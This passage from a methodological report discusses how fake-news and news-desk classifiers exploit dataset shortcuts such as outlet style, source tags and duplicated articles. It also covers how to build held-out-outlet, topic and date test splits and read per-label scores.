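Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, had found similar problems in two other corpora. In FakeNewsNet, which includes GossipCop, the top words for reliable news were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards". Those for unreliable news were mostly parts of celebrities' names, such as "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact-checking sites that supplied the articles, which tend to pick unreliable stories with sensational headlines about celebrities. One article about celebrities' reactions to a terrorist attack in New York is labelled "unreliable"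 for no reason apparent in its text. A classifier that associates celebrities with unreliable news would be scored as correct on that article.

In r/Fakeddit, a corpus of about a million Reddit posts, the top words for the reliable class included "psbattle", which opens post titles in a forum for photo-editing contests. The top words for the unreliable class included "colorized" and "mrw", internet shorthand for "my reaction when". The number "2018" was associated with reliable news in FakeNewsNet but with unreliable news in r/Fakeddit, so a classifier that relied on it in one corpus would be pushed towards the wrong class in the other.

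Zhou and colleagues also recommend comparing the simple classifier with a strong one. On FakeNewsNet, logistic regression on titles alone reached about 78% accuracy, and BERT with the full article reached 81%. On r/Fakeddit, the bag of words scored 86.91%, slightly above the published BERT result of 86.44%. A small gap is suspicious only if the top words are also poor reasons to choose the label. For a sport desk, "goalkeeper" is a good reason, and a bag of words should do well.

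Article length needs a separate check because Verma's method scales every article's vector to the same magnitude. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, reports that fake articles in one Urdu corpus average 117 words and real ones 35, so a classifier could do well on that corpus by counting words. In ISOT the averages are much closer, at 437 and 396 words.

### Source tags and repeated articles

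Reuters stories usually open with a city and the agency's name in brackets. This tag appears in 99.2% of ISOT's real articles and 0.04% of its fake ones. *FakeSwarm* had already reported that texts opening with "Reuters" were always real, and removed the source information before training.

Repeated articles are a different problem, since a classifier can memorise the label of a text that appears in both training and test sets. In an ordinary random split of ISOT, 1,739 of 8,978 test articles, or 19.4%, also occurred word for word in training. Verma measured the effect of both problems with logistic regression on titles and article text:

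| Preparation of the corpus | F1 on a random split |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.9935 |
| Repeated articles removed | 0.9865 |
| Reuters tag removed | 0.9886 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 |

Verma writes that memorised text accounts for roughly a fifth of the uncleaned test score. But removing the repeats lowers F1 by only 0.7 points, because the classifier labels almost all the other articles correctly too. Neither the tag nor the repeats explain why the corpus is so easy.

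The search for repeated articles has to come before the split, and exact matching finds only some of them. In the French corpus, Sobhy compared hashes, short codes computed from the full text, and removed only 132 of 87,769 articles. This method misses an agency story if one newspaper changes a single word. For their benchmark, misinfo-general, Verhoeven and colleagues used exact matching and also dropped articles in which more than 5% of sentences repeated sentences from the same publisher. The two steps removed about 1.5 million of 6.7 million articles. Many of the repeats were scraping errors, such as "403 Forbidden" messages, which a classifier could have used to recognise the site.

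The search should also cover different outlets. *Sampling the News Producers* (2018) describes a series of stories that ran word for word on both Infowars, a conspiracy site, and Fox News. If articles are labeled by publisher, the same text can then get two different labels.

### Fewer articles and fewer words

A learning curve shows how the score rises with the number of training articles. On the cleaned ISOT corpus, logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.68 with 135 articles, 0.87 with 271 and 0.93 with 543. The remaining 26,634 articles added less than five points. Verma takes this as a sign that the classifier learned a shallow signal, since a few hundred examples would hardly teach it to check facts. This inference depends on the task, because a classifier might also need only a few hundred articles to learn legitimate differences between sport and economy news.

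To test whether the builder could remove the shortcut by filtering the text, Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights and removed the top ones from the vocabulary, along with any word pairs that contained them. F1 fell from 0.981 to 0.976 without the top 10 words, 0.960 without the top 100 and 0.926 without the top 1,000. The shortcut is therefore spread across the way the articles are written, and no short list of banned words would remove it. Like the learning curve, this result has to be read alongside the word list, because a good desk classifier would also still work well after many words were deleted. An article about a football match, for example, has plenty of other words that identify it as sport.

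### A stronger model on the same articles

If the linear classifiers relied on style only because they were too simple to do anything else, a stronger model should do better on unfamiliar articles. Verma tested this with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the same articles and splits. In one split, the real articles were about politics in the training set and world news in the test set, and the fake articles also came from different subject categories.

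The table compares DistilBERT with the best linear classifier. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Linear classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| F1, new topics | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| Average precision, random split | 0.9995 | 1.000 |
| Average precision, new topics | 0.948 | 0.871 |
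| ROC-AUC, random split | 0.9995 | 1.000 |
| ROC-AUC, new topics | 0.987 | 0.965 |

DistilBERT was better on the random split but lost more on new topics, where it labelled almost every article as fake. The F1 scores exaggerate the loss in ranking ability, partly because fake articles made up 12% of the new-topic test set and 46% of the random one. Average precision also tends to fall when a label becomes rarer, although Verma treats it as unaffected. ROC-AUC does not depend on label proportions, and it also fell further for DistilBERT, by 3.5 points compared with 1.2.

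The validation scores did not show the failure. Verma drew the validation articles from the training topics, as anyone building a classifier without labels from the new corpus would have to, and DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on them. It failed on new topics in all five training runs, with an average F1 of 0.26.

Verma concludes that DistilBERT used its extra capacity to exploit the shortcut. The experiment supports this but does not isolate the effect of capacity, because DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits, which the linear models did not. Verma argues that the richer input could only have favoured DistilBERT, but punctuation is part of house style, so it may have made the shortcut easier to learn. The subject categories can also reflect different site sections or collection dates, not just different topics. Verma tested only one pretrained model and did not tune its settings.

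### Altered facts and short claims

A more direct test changes the facts and leaves the style alone. *SoK* (2023), a review of misinformation detection, reports such a test for a neural network trained on ISOT. The network's accuracy was 0.995 on ISOT and 0.987 on a scrubbed version of the text. The reviewers then collected 100 recent articles each from Reuters and the *New York Times*, and altered names, verbs and statistics in half of them to make those articles inaccurate. The network's accuracy on the two half-altered sets was 0.507 and 0.492.

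A classifier whose output does not depend on the facts should score about 0.5 here, however often it labels articles "real". If it labels a share t of both the altered and the unaltered articles real, its accuracy is t/2 + (1 − t)/2 = 1/2. The evidence that the classifier recognised Reuters in particular is weaker, because its scores on the unaltered sets, 0.727 for Reuters and 0.673 for the *New York Times*, were not significantly different.

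Verma also tested the ISOT classifiers on LIAR, a set of short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. ROC-AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the best linear classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which would have been right for 56% of the statements.

These scores are close to chance, but part of the failure may come from the change of format. The LIAR statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415, so a classifier trained on articles has very little text on which to base a prediction. The result is good evidence that the classifiers did not learn to recognise false claims. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform on news articles from other outlets, and Verma recommends repeating the test on such a corpus.

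### Predicting the outlet

The last probe retrains the classifier to predict each article's outlet instead of its label. If the classifier can predict the outlet, and the mix of labels differs between outlets, it could use the outlet as a shortcut to predict the label.

Baly and colleagues ran this probe on the AllSides articles after removing the names of authors and outlets. BERT identified the correct outlet out of 73 for 80.1% of articles. Always guessing the most common outlet would have been correct for 10.2%. Macro-F1 was lower, at 0.60, so outlets with fewer articles were probably harder to recognise.

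Verhoeven and colleagues got a very different result on misinfo-general. Their classifier predicted the publisher with a Matthews correlation of only 0.18, compared with 0.46 when the same kind of classifier predicted reliability. F1 for publisher prediction was 0.14 when weighted by publisher size and 0.04 when every publisher counted equally. The classifier could recognise only the most prolific publishers.

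Some of the difference may come from the task, since each year of misinfo-general has 92 to 438 publishers. Cleaning probably helped too, because Verhoeven and colleagues masked publishers' references to themselves and removed repeated sentences as well as repeated articles. But their classifier was also more limited, because they froze the main body of their encoder, DeBERTa, and trained little more than the output layers, whereas Baly and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT. A frozen encoder may miss stylistic cues that a fully trained one would detect.

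Zhou and colleagues give a reason to take this last explanation seriously. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict publisher-level reliability on the 2018 edition of NELA, the series of corpora from which misinfo-general was built. They then shuffled the labels between sites. Articles from the same site still shared a label, but the label was now unrelated to reliability, so the model could do well only by memorising which site had which label. On a random split where guessing gives 50%, RoBERTa's accuracy was 95.0% with the shuffled labels and 96.9% with the real ones. With titles alone, it reached 74.4% on the shuffled labels.

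Memorising one of two labels per site is easier than identifying the site, so the 95.0% score is not directly comparable with those on misinfo-general. The classifier with real labels may also have learned something about reliability, but it could have achieved nearly its full score without doing so. Fine-tuning all of DeBERTa on misinfo-general would show how much of the low outlet score is due to cleaning and how much to the frozen encoder.

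The unit of shuffling affects what a shuffled-label control can detect. Verma shuffled ISOT's labels article by article, and ROC-AUC fell to 0.497, as expected when there is nothing to learn. That control checks the code for leaks, such as test labels reaching the training process. It cannot detect outlet memorisation, because it breaks the link between outlet and label.

### Why a passed probe does not clear the corpus

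A probe can find only the cues its classifier can use. A bag of words misses punctuation, a hash misses a lightly edited article, and a frozen encoder may miss style that full fine-tuning would use. At least one probe should therefore use the same model and training procedure as the final classifier.

A classifier can also use a shortcut without identifying the exact outlet. Suppose 200 unreliable sites use the same web template and 200 reliable ones use agency copy. A classifier might separate the two groups almost perfectly but fail the outlet probe because it cannot tell sites within either group apart. Misinfo-general still contains publishers' own bylines, attribution messages and donation requests. Despite the low outlet score, Verhoeven and colleagues' reliability classifier did worse on publishers that were not in its training data.

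## Building test sets that reproduce the shift

Probes can show that a shortcut is available to a classifier, but not how much accuracy the classifier loses when the shortcut stops working. To measure that loss, the builder has to hold part of the corpus out of training, such as whole outlets, topics, events, years or one political side, and test on it. A test set built this way can only reproduce differences that exist within the labelled corpus.

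### One test set for two training sets

Comparing a random split with a held-out-publisher split can misstate the effect of unseen outlets, because the two test sets contain different articles and one set may be harder. Baly and colleagues avoided this problem with the AllSides articles by using the same test set for both measurements.

They built the test set from 100 articles from each of 12 outlets, 1,200 in all, and set aside the other 5,470 articles from those outlets. For the held-out-publisher test, they trained a classifier on 22,969 articles from 46 other outlets and used 5,098 articles from a further 15 outlets for validation. For a second classifier, they returned the 5,470 articles to the pool and divided it at random into 26,828 training and 6,709 validation articles. Only the second classifier was therefore trained on other articles from the 12 test outlets.

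| Classifier | Accuracy, outlets seen | Accuracy, outlets unseen | Macro-F1, seen | Macro-F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 66.2% | 32.3% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% | 0.80 | 0.36 |

BERT lost 43 points and was then less accurate than a rule that gives every article the same label. Its macro-F1 was still higher, because the rule scores zero on two of the three labels. The training set with familiar outlets was 17% larger, but this is unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

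A classifier can do worse than one that always gives the same label if it has learned to associate each leaning with the style of particular outlets. It may then mislabel most articles from an unfamiliar outlet because they resemble those of a familiar outlet with a different leaning. One outlet makes up a twelfth of this test set, so mislabeling its articles can lower the score by up to 8.3 percentage points. The 1,200 articles therefore provide much less information about new outlets than their number suggests. Baly and colleagues also used only one set of 12 test outlets and trained each model once, so the score on another 12 could be quite different from 36.8%.

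### How much the choice of outlets matters

Zhou and colleagues measured this variation with the RoBERTa reliability classifier that had reached 96.9% accuracy on a random split of NELA. They randomly divided the sites into separate training, validation and test groups five times and retrained the classifier each time. Average accuracy fell to 80.4%, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points. Accuracy was above 90% on the best split and below 60% on the worst, compared with 50% for guessing.

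Someone who had drawn only the best of these splits would have thought the classifier nearly ready for use, and someone who had drawn only the worst would have abandoned it. Even the average is uncertain. With five splits, a rough 95% interval for it is

80.4 ± 2.78 × 11.9/√5 = 80.4 ± 14.8

or about 66% to 95%. To narrow this to five points either way would take about 25 splits. That is expensive with a fine-tuned encoder but easy with a bag of words, though a simple model may understate the spread. Logistic regression on titles averaged 67.2% with a standard deviation of only 4.1.

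Zhou and colleagues suspected that a test site is easy when it resembles a training site with the same label. For each test site they calculated

distance to the nearest training site with the other label / distance to the nearest training site with the same label

The ten sites with the highest accuracy had ratios about twice as high as the ten with the lowest, on all four distance measures. But the distances were measured in RoBERTa's own internal representation, which its output layer also uses to pick the label. Correctly classified sites would tend to lie near training sites with the same label anyway, so this result is fairly weak support for the explanation. The warning that newly founded unreliable sites may fall at the low end of the range is still reasonable.

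A practical compromise is to divide the outlets into five or ten groups with a similar mix of labels, then train once per group, holding that group out for testing. Every outlet then gets a score from a classifier trained without its articles. The builder should report the spread between outlets as well as the average, and resample outlets rather than articles when calculating an interval. Sobhy gives an interval of 78.2% to 81.6% for accuracy on the four unseen French outlets. It reflects the chance involved in drawing articles from those four, and doesn't indicate how a fifth outlet would score.

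### Six things to withhold

Misinfo-general, a benchmark from Verhoeven and colleagues, has 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. Its six axes of shift cover most of what a test set builder might want to hold out.

| Axis | Training articles | Test articles |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One year | Other years, from publishers seen in training |
| Event | No COVID-19 keywords | At least one COVID-19 keyword |
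| Topic | The largest topics | The smallest topics, about 20% of articles |
| Publisher | The most prolific publishers | The least prolific, about 20% of articles |
| Political leaning | Centre and one side | The other side |
| Type of misinformation | Some reliable articles and all but one unreliable type | Other reliable articles and the remaining type |

Dates and publishers come with the articles, and leanings and types come from a rating site, but topics and events have to be identified from the text. Verhoeven and colleagues used a language model to turn each article into a list of numbers, grouped similar articles into thousands of events per year, and merged the events into ten topics by their vocabulary. For the pandemic, they used a keyword list that included words as general as "mask" and "lockdown". This puts some irrelevant articles in the test set, but that is better than leaving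 pandemic articles in training, as a narrower list would have done.

They trained their mostly frozen DeBERTa encoder to separate reliable from unreliable articles, counting satire as unreliable. They repeated every split except the event split for each of the six years. The table gives the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. "Familiar" articles are a random sample from the same pool as the training articles.

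| Held out | Familiar articles | Held-out articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
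| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

The largest loss, −0.37, probably overstates the effect of training without right-leaning outlets. The familiar articles in that row come from the centre and the left, and the classifier scored 0.56 on them, compared with 0.46 on the random split. Measured from 0.46, the loss is 0.27. Right-leaning articles may also be harder to classify even when the outlets are familiar. Testing the same right-leaning articles with and without other right-leaning articles in training would separate this difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity, as the AllSides design does for outlets.

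The gain on COVID-19 also needs careful interpretation, because Verhoeven and colleagues pooled all six years for this split. The training set could therefore include articles that the same publishers released from 2020 to 2022 on any subject but the pandemic. The result suggests that publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else, but it does not show that a classifier trained in 2019 would have worked well on articles from 2020. By contrast, in *T³SVFND* (2025), a study of fake news in short videos, the existing detectors that combine text with sound or images all did markedly worse when the test events were absent from training.

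The topic split is also mild. In 2020 the held-out topics were local politics, crime, conflict and the Biden administration, while the training topics included federal elections. Anyone building a test set who expects a real change of subject should choose the held-out topics by hand.

The publisher loss looks small compared with BERT's large drop on AllSides, though the two scores are on different scales. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the small loss to the variety of publishers in the training data, and the loss grew to about 0.5 when they trained on only one publisher per type. They also point out that a few prolific publishers dominate an average over articles, which hides poor results on small publishers. The frozen encoder may also have limited the loss, if it was less able to pick up house style.

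Small outlets tend to specialise, so a test set split by topic can overlap with one split by publisher. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore checked how many articles their topic and publisher test sets shared. The overlap was between 6% and 33% higher than chance, depending on the year, which they considered too small to explain why the two losses are so similar. Anyone who makes several splits of one corpus can run the same check in a few minutes.

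### Keeping label proportions comparable

Holding out an outlet or topic usually also changes the share of each label, so a fall in F1 combines the effect of the new outlet or topic with the effect of the new label shares. In Verma's test on new ISOT topics, for instance, fake articles were much rarer than in the random split.

Verma resampled the new-topic test set to restore the random split's share of 46.1% fake articles. The set has about 1,310 fake articles and 9,710 real ones, so Verma kept all the fake articles and drew about 1,530 of the real ones, repeating this 20 times and averaging the scores.

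| Classifier | F1, random split | F1, new topics | F1, new topics, matched proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.943 |
| DistilBERT | 0.999 | 0.259 | 0.689 |

About three quarters of the linear classifier's apparent loss disappears. DistilBERT still loses 31 points, so its failure is only partly due to the rarity of fake articles.

With many labels, weighting is simpler than resampling and discards nothing. Each held-out article gets the weight

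share of its label in the random test set / share of its label in the held-out test set

and the builder calculates precision, recall and F1 from weighted counts. If economy makes up 9% of the random test set and 18% of the held-out one, each held-out economy article counts as half an article. Weighting cannot rescue a label with very few test articles. If the held-out outlets published ten satirical pieces, the satire score will be unreliable under any weights.

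It is better to prevent some of the problem when choosing the outlets. Verhoeven and colleagues balanced their publisher split by political leaning. Sobhy chose the four unseen outlets before training to match the range of formats in the training corpus, and took 300 articles per desk. Equal numbers make the desks easy to compare, but overall accuracy on such a set differs from what users will see, so the report should also give the score with desks in their natural proportions.

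### Copies on both sides of the split

News agency stories can appear in both the training and test sets even when the test outlet is held out of training. If a coastal paper is in the test set and a national daily is in the training set, a story that both bought from the same agency appears in both sets, and the classifier may have memorized its label.

This is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full corpus and many partners were missing. Their method has these steps:

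1. Delete every line that occurs in at least 20 articles, such as login prompts and standard disclaimers.
2. Take the first 2,000 characters of each article and list every run of five consecutive words, called a shingle.
3. Compare two articles by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together.
4. Link two articles from different outlets if the similarity is at least 0.6, and join linked articles into chains.

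Comparing every pair of articles would take too long, so they used MinHash. It puts all possible shingles in a random order and records which of an article's shingles comes first. They did this with 64 different orders. The share of orders in which two articles have the same first shingle estimates their Jaccard similarity. An index then uses these short records to find pairs that are likely to be similar.

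Without the first step, 27 of 150 inspected linked pairs were false matches, all caused by shared boilerplate. Applying it left 119 pairs, of which 116 were real copies, but it also missed seven other real copies. An AI assistant drafted the labels behind these counts, but two authors checked 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether a pair was a real copy. The threshold of 0.6 is only a starting point. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) recommends tuning the threshold and the shingle length on a labelled sample, and found three-word shingles best on its own news data. The neural model in *RETSim* (2023) grouped reprints of historical news articles somewhat better than MinHash did.

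Jaccard similarity understates copying when an article has been shortened. If a newspaper prints the first 40% of an agency story, the similarity is only about 0.4, although every sentence is copied. Containment, the share of one article's shingles that also occur in the other, would be 1 for the shortened version. Sobhy used containment of five-word runs to compare the 2,100 articles from unseen outlets with the training set, and flagged 16 with a value above 0.5. Removing them changed macro-F1 by less than 0.001. Copying was evidently a minor problem in that test, but it may not be in other corpora, since Metales and colleagues found a much higher rate.

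When a chain of copies crosses the split, the builder should delete the training copy and keep the test copy. Deleting from the test set would remove mostly agency stories, so the set would no longer resemble what the new outlet prints. Newspapers with the same owner should also go on the same side of the split, since shared ownership accounted for 40 of the 123 real copies found among the 150 inspected pairs. News agencies accounted for 52.

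No threshold detects a thorough rewrite. The method found 92% of reprints that Metales and colleagues had edited the way client newspapers do, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten. Separating the training and test dates by several days gives some protection. Zhou and colleagues found that over 60 sources published more than 100 articles about one trade agreement within two days, and most rewrites of a story probably appear about as quickly.

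### Holding out the validation articles

Developers use validation articles to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep and which of several models to release. If those articles come from the same outlets as the training articles, each decision favours the model that best exploits the outlets' house style. In an extreme case, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from familiar topics and 0.26 on articles from new topics.

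The solution is to split the articles so that the training, validation and test sets share no outlets, or no topics, depending on the shift. Baly and colleagues did this, with 46 outlets for training, 15 for validation and 12 for testing. Verhoeven and colleagues instead drew validation articles at random from the training pool for every axis, so their early stopping may have favoured performance on familiar articles. Choosing the stopping point differently might have reduced some of the losses in performance.

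Even without labels from the new corpus, the builder can divide the training pool by topic or outlet. In practice, each label needs at least three topics or outlets, and many more for a stable estimate. The real news in ISOT has only two subjects, so with one in the training set and the other in the test set, none is left to hold out for validation.

A validation set built for one shift may not predict performance well under another. The language models that Boglioni and colleagues tested showed no consistent relation between scores on different shifted sets. If a classifier will be used on articles from new outlets and later dates, its validation set should include both.

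### When a date split shows a loss

A date split reveals a loss only if something the classifier relies on has changed by the test date. People often recommend this split as the realistic test, since a classifier always works on articles written after its training. But if the outlets stay the same, their house style mostly does too, and a shortcut based on style keeps working.

When Verma trained on earlier ISOT articles and tested on later ones, the best linear classifier had an average precision of 0.996, compared with 0.9995 on the random split and 0.948 on new topics. DistilBERT, which had failed on new topics, scored 0.9999 on the later articles. Zhou and colleagues trained on NELA articles from 2018, tested on each month of 2019, and found no clear decline over the year. In both corpora the label depends on the source, so the date split left the easiest cue in place. Zhou and colleagues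 still advise splitting by date as well as by source, because a longer gap or a major event could give a different result.

Desk labels depend more on subject, and their accuracy did fall on later articles. Sobhy's classifier had an accuracy of 82.1% on later articles from the same 13 French outlets, compared with 86.0% on the random split and 79.9% on unseen outlets. Recall on the later articles ranged from 96.9% for sport to 57.2% for economy. For science and technology it was only 59.8%, compared with 83.3% on unseen outlets. Part of that difference may come from the labels, because the unseen-outlet test contained only articles whose web address gave a clear section, which Sobhy notes favours some desks. Even so, someone who tested only on unseen outlets would have missed the low recall for science and technology on later articles.

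The year-by-year results from misinfo-general show that the effect of time is hard to isolate. The results are Matthews correlations for classifiers trained on a single year from 2018 onwards.

| Tested on | Trained on 2018 | Trained on 2019 | Trained on 2020 | Trained on 2021 | Trained on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 2018 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
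| 2019 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2020 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 2022 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The losses are small down a column, where the same classifier is tested on different years. The classifier trained on 2018 articles falls from 0.42 to 0.39 on articles from 2020. The losses look larger along a row, where different classifiers are tested on the same year, since the classifier trained on 2020 articles scores 0.47 on that year. But the 2020 training data had about twice as many articles as the 2018 data and many more publishers, so age does not explain all of the difference. The classifier trained on 2022 articles even did slightly better on 2019 articles than the one trained on 2019.

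Verhoeven and colleagues note that the pattern follows the overlap in publishers. The sets of publishers for 2020, 2021 and 2022 are at least 80% the same, and classifiers transfer well between those years. The 2017 set shares only 16% or 17% with them, and every classifier does badly on 2017. The size of the loss over time is also uncertain, because the cross-year scores in the grid average 0.40, so the 0.33 in the earlier table can't be a plain average of the same numbers.

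Recent work outside this benchmark mostly finds some loss. *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers* (2026) predicts whether a news article that fits no existing topic will later become part of a new one. It uses forward chaining, in which a model trains on everything up to a cutoff and predicts the next period, and the cutoff then moves forward. The scores were lower than in ordinary cross-validation, where a model can train on articles published after those it is tested on. Each forward-chained model also had fewer training articles, which accounts for some of the gap. A random split with the same number of training articles would show how much of the gap comes from training size.

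Scores may drop most on rare labels. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Stepanova and Ross in which scores were lower on later test data than on a random split, and fell disproportionately for minority classes. The best model can also change over time. In *Drift Happens* (2026), the image classifiers that scored best on their own period declined the most on later years and eventually lost their lead. If news classifiers behave the same way, the model that scores best on this month's articles may not be the best one for next year's.

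### Splits for three intended uses

**New outlets.** The main test holds out whole publishers and repeats until every outlet has been in the test set once. Newspapers with the same owner stay in the same group, and validation uses separate outlets. If the new outlets lean toward a political side that is scarce in training, the builder should add a split that withholds the closest political side from training, since such splits produced some of the largest performance losses in misinfo-general. A date split adds little for this kind of shift.

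If the classifier will be used on later months from the same outlets, the right test is forward chaining on those outlets (training on earlier months and testing on later ones), with separate scores for each month and label. The test months should be later than the encoder's pretraining data. If new outlets may be added, four test groups are more useful than one: familiar outlets in familiar months, familiar outlets in later months, new outlets in familiar months, and new outlets in later months. The first three show how much each change lowers scores by itself, and the fourth shows whether the two drops add up or compound.

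No split of a single-country corpus reproduces a move to a new country. Sobhy's outlets are all based in France, and Sobhy has not validated the desks on French-language media in Belgium, Switzerland, Quebec or Africa. Misinfo-general contains only English articles, mostly from American publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that its split by political leaning can serve as a weak stand-in, because the two sides differ in norms and values, but the results on that split are not encouraging. With labelled articles from several countries, the builder can hold out one country at a time, though three or four countries will give only a very rough idea of how much results vary between countries.

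Testing on somebody else's corpus is another option, but the result is hard to interpret. Suprem and Pu (2022), in *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, fine-tuned a BERT model on each of nine fake-news datasets and tested it on all nine. The average score was 0.86 on a model's own test set and 0.55 on the others. The datasets include tweets, headlines and full articles, and their labels come from different sources, so any of these differences could cause a low score.

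Someone building a test set for a new country needs labelled articles from that country, and can also use them to check whether the labels still mean the same thing. About 100 articles per label are enough to estimate recall to within ten percentage points, if they come from many outlets. Articles from a single newspaper mostly measure how well the classifier does on that newspaper.

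## Measuring the loss label by label

The overall score can hide poor performance on individual labels, even when the test set reproduces the shift. The classifier correctly labels 93.9% of test articles from the weekly *JDD*, one of the 13 outlets in Sobhy's French corpus. This is its highest accuracy at any outlet, but its F1 for *JDD*'s economy articles is 0.316, so anyone using it to count the paper's economic coverage would get a poor count.

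Macro-F1 gives economy the same weight as every other desk, so it should reveal the problem. *JDD*'s macro-F1 is low, at 0.691, but this is partly because *JDD* has no science articles in the test set and the average counts the missing desk as a zero. Over the six desks that are present, macro-F1 is 0.81. A builder who compares outlets should leave absent labels out of the average and say which ones they were.

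### Why some labels fail first

Rare labels give a classifier less to learn from. Verhoeven and colleagues estimated that having ten times as many training articles from a publisher in misinfo-general multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 1.91. If the classifier was right on half of a publisher's articles, that increase would raise its accuracy on them to about 66%.

Rarity explains only part of the difference in F1 between labels. Sport and economy each make up a little over 9% of the French corpus, yet on the random split F1 is 0.964 for sport and 0.744 for economy. Sport has its own vocabulary, whereas the words that counted most towards economy included "euros" and "sncf", the French national railway, which is also in the news for strikes and accidents.

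When the text is ambiguous, a classifier tends to choose the broader label. Suppose an article is equally typical of the economy and society desks. Society accounts for 22.1% of the corpus and economy for 9.3%, so if the label must be one of these two, Bayes' rule gives society a probability of 22.1/(22.1 + 9.3), or 70%. A classifier that always picks the more probable label will file every such article under society. It will be right 70% of the time and miss all the economy articles among them.

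The number of outlets behind a label matters as well as the number of articles. A classifier trained on ten thousand satirical articles from one website learns to recognise that website, and another satirical site may look quite different.

### Seven desks at four new outlets

Sobhy used a table of 74 rules to map the French outlets' section names to the seven desks. GPT-OSS-120B, a large language model, labelled the 24,335 articles whose web address did not clearly indicate a desk. *Le Monde* supplies 37.8% of the corpus, and no other outlet supplies more than 10.4%.

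On the random split, the fine-tuned CamemBERT encoder reached a macro-F1 of 0.847 with headline and text, and 0.794 with headlines alone. A bag-of-words classifier with headline and text reached 0.812.

The four unseen outlets are the daily *Libération*, the weekly *Le Nouvel Obs* and the broadcasters BFMTV and Franceinfo. The same 74 rules covered all 2,100 of their articles, 300 per desk. Macro-F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.799. This fall is larger than the variation across five training runs, where the score ranged from 0.786 to 0.816.

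The table also includes recall from a larger test on the 13 familiar outlets. The first score column shows F1 and the other two show recall, so scores are comparable only within a column or between the last two columns.

| Desk | Share of corpus | F1, random split | Recall, unseen outlets | Recall, familiar outlets, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 9.6% | 0.964 | 0.867 | 0.969 |
| Culture and leisure | 20.9% | 0.924 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
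| International | 21.3% | 0.902 | 0.867 | 0.868 |
| Politics | 12.0% | 0.843 | 0.870 | 0.885 |
| Society | 22.1% | 0.796 | 0.810 | 0.746 |
| Science and technology | 4.8% | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.598 |
| Economy | 9.3% | 0.744 | 0.517 | 0.572 |

Macro-F1 fell by less than five points, and two labels account for about 70% of that loss. F1 fell from 0.744 to 0.630 for economy and from 0.796 to 0.674 for society. Culture, international, politics and science lost only about one point on average.

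Sport still had the highest F1 of any desk, although its score fell from 0.964 to 0.915. The classifier missed 13% of sport articles at the new outlets, compared with 3% in the larger test on familiar ones. If a researcher used it to compare the volume of sports coverage between old and new outlets, classification errors would account for part of the difference.

Sobhy also checked whether the classifier had simply learned patterns specific to *Le Monde*. Cutting that paper's training articles to 6,377, to match the next largest outlet, left macro-F1 on the unseen outlets at 0.802. This is reassuring about average performance, but it would be more useful to know whether economy recall changed.

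### Reading a confusion matrix for an absorbing label

A label that absorbs doubtful cases has a column total well above its row total: the classifier predicts it more often than it occurs. The ratio can be calculated from published scores even when the matrix is missing, because

number predicted / number true = recall / precision

On the unseen outlets, recall for society is 0.810 and precision is 0.577. The ratio of recall to precision is 1.40, so the classifier assigned about 421 articles to society when there were 300. For economy the ratio is 0.517/0.807, or 0.64, so the classifier assigned about 192 articles to economy when there were 300.

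The classifier predicted society too often. Of its 421 society predictions, 243 were correct and 178 were wrong. Those 178 made up 42% of its roughly 422 errors, though society is one of seven labels. The largest group of articles mislabeled as society was the 64 from economy, followed by 29 from science.

The classifier labeled 64 economy articles as society. Economy had only about 37 false positives from all the other desks combined, so at most about that many society articles can have been labeled economy. Equal numbers of errors in both directions would have left the totals for each desk roughly right, but this imbalance distorts the totals as well as the individual labels.

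Researchers often divide each row of a confusion matrix by its total, so that the diagonal shows recall. This hides absorption when labels differ in size, since 5% of a large desk's articles can outnumber 50% of a small desk's. The builder should also check the raw counts.

### What a balanced test set does to precision

Part of the drop in society's precision comes from the change in label frequency, since precision falls when a label becomes rarer. Sobhy's unseen pool has equal numbers of texts from every desk, so society makes up 14% of it, compared with about 22% of the random test set.

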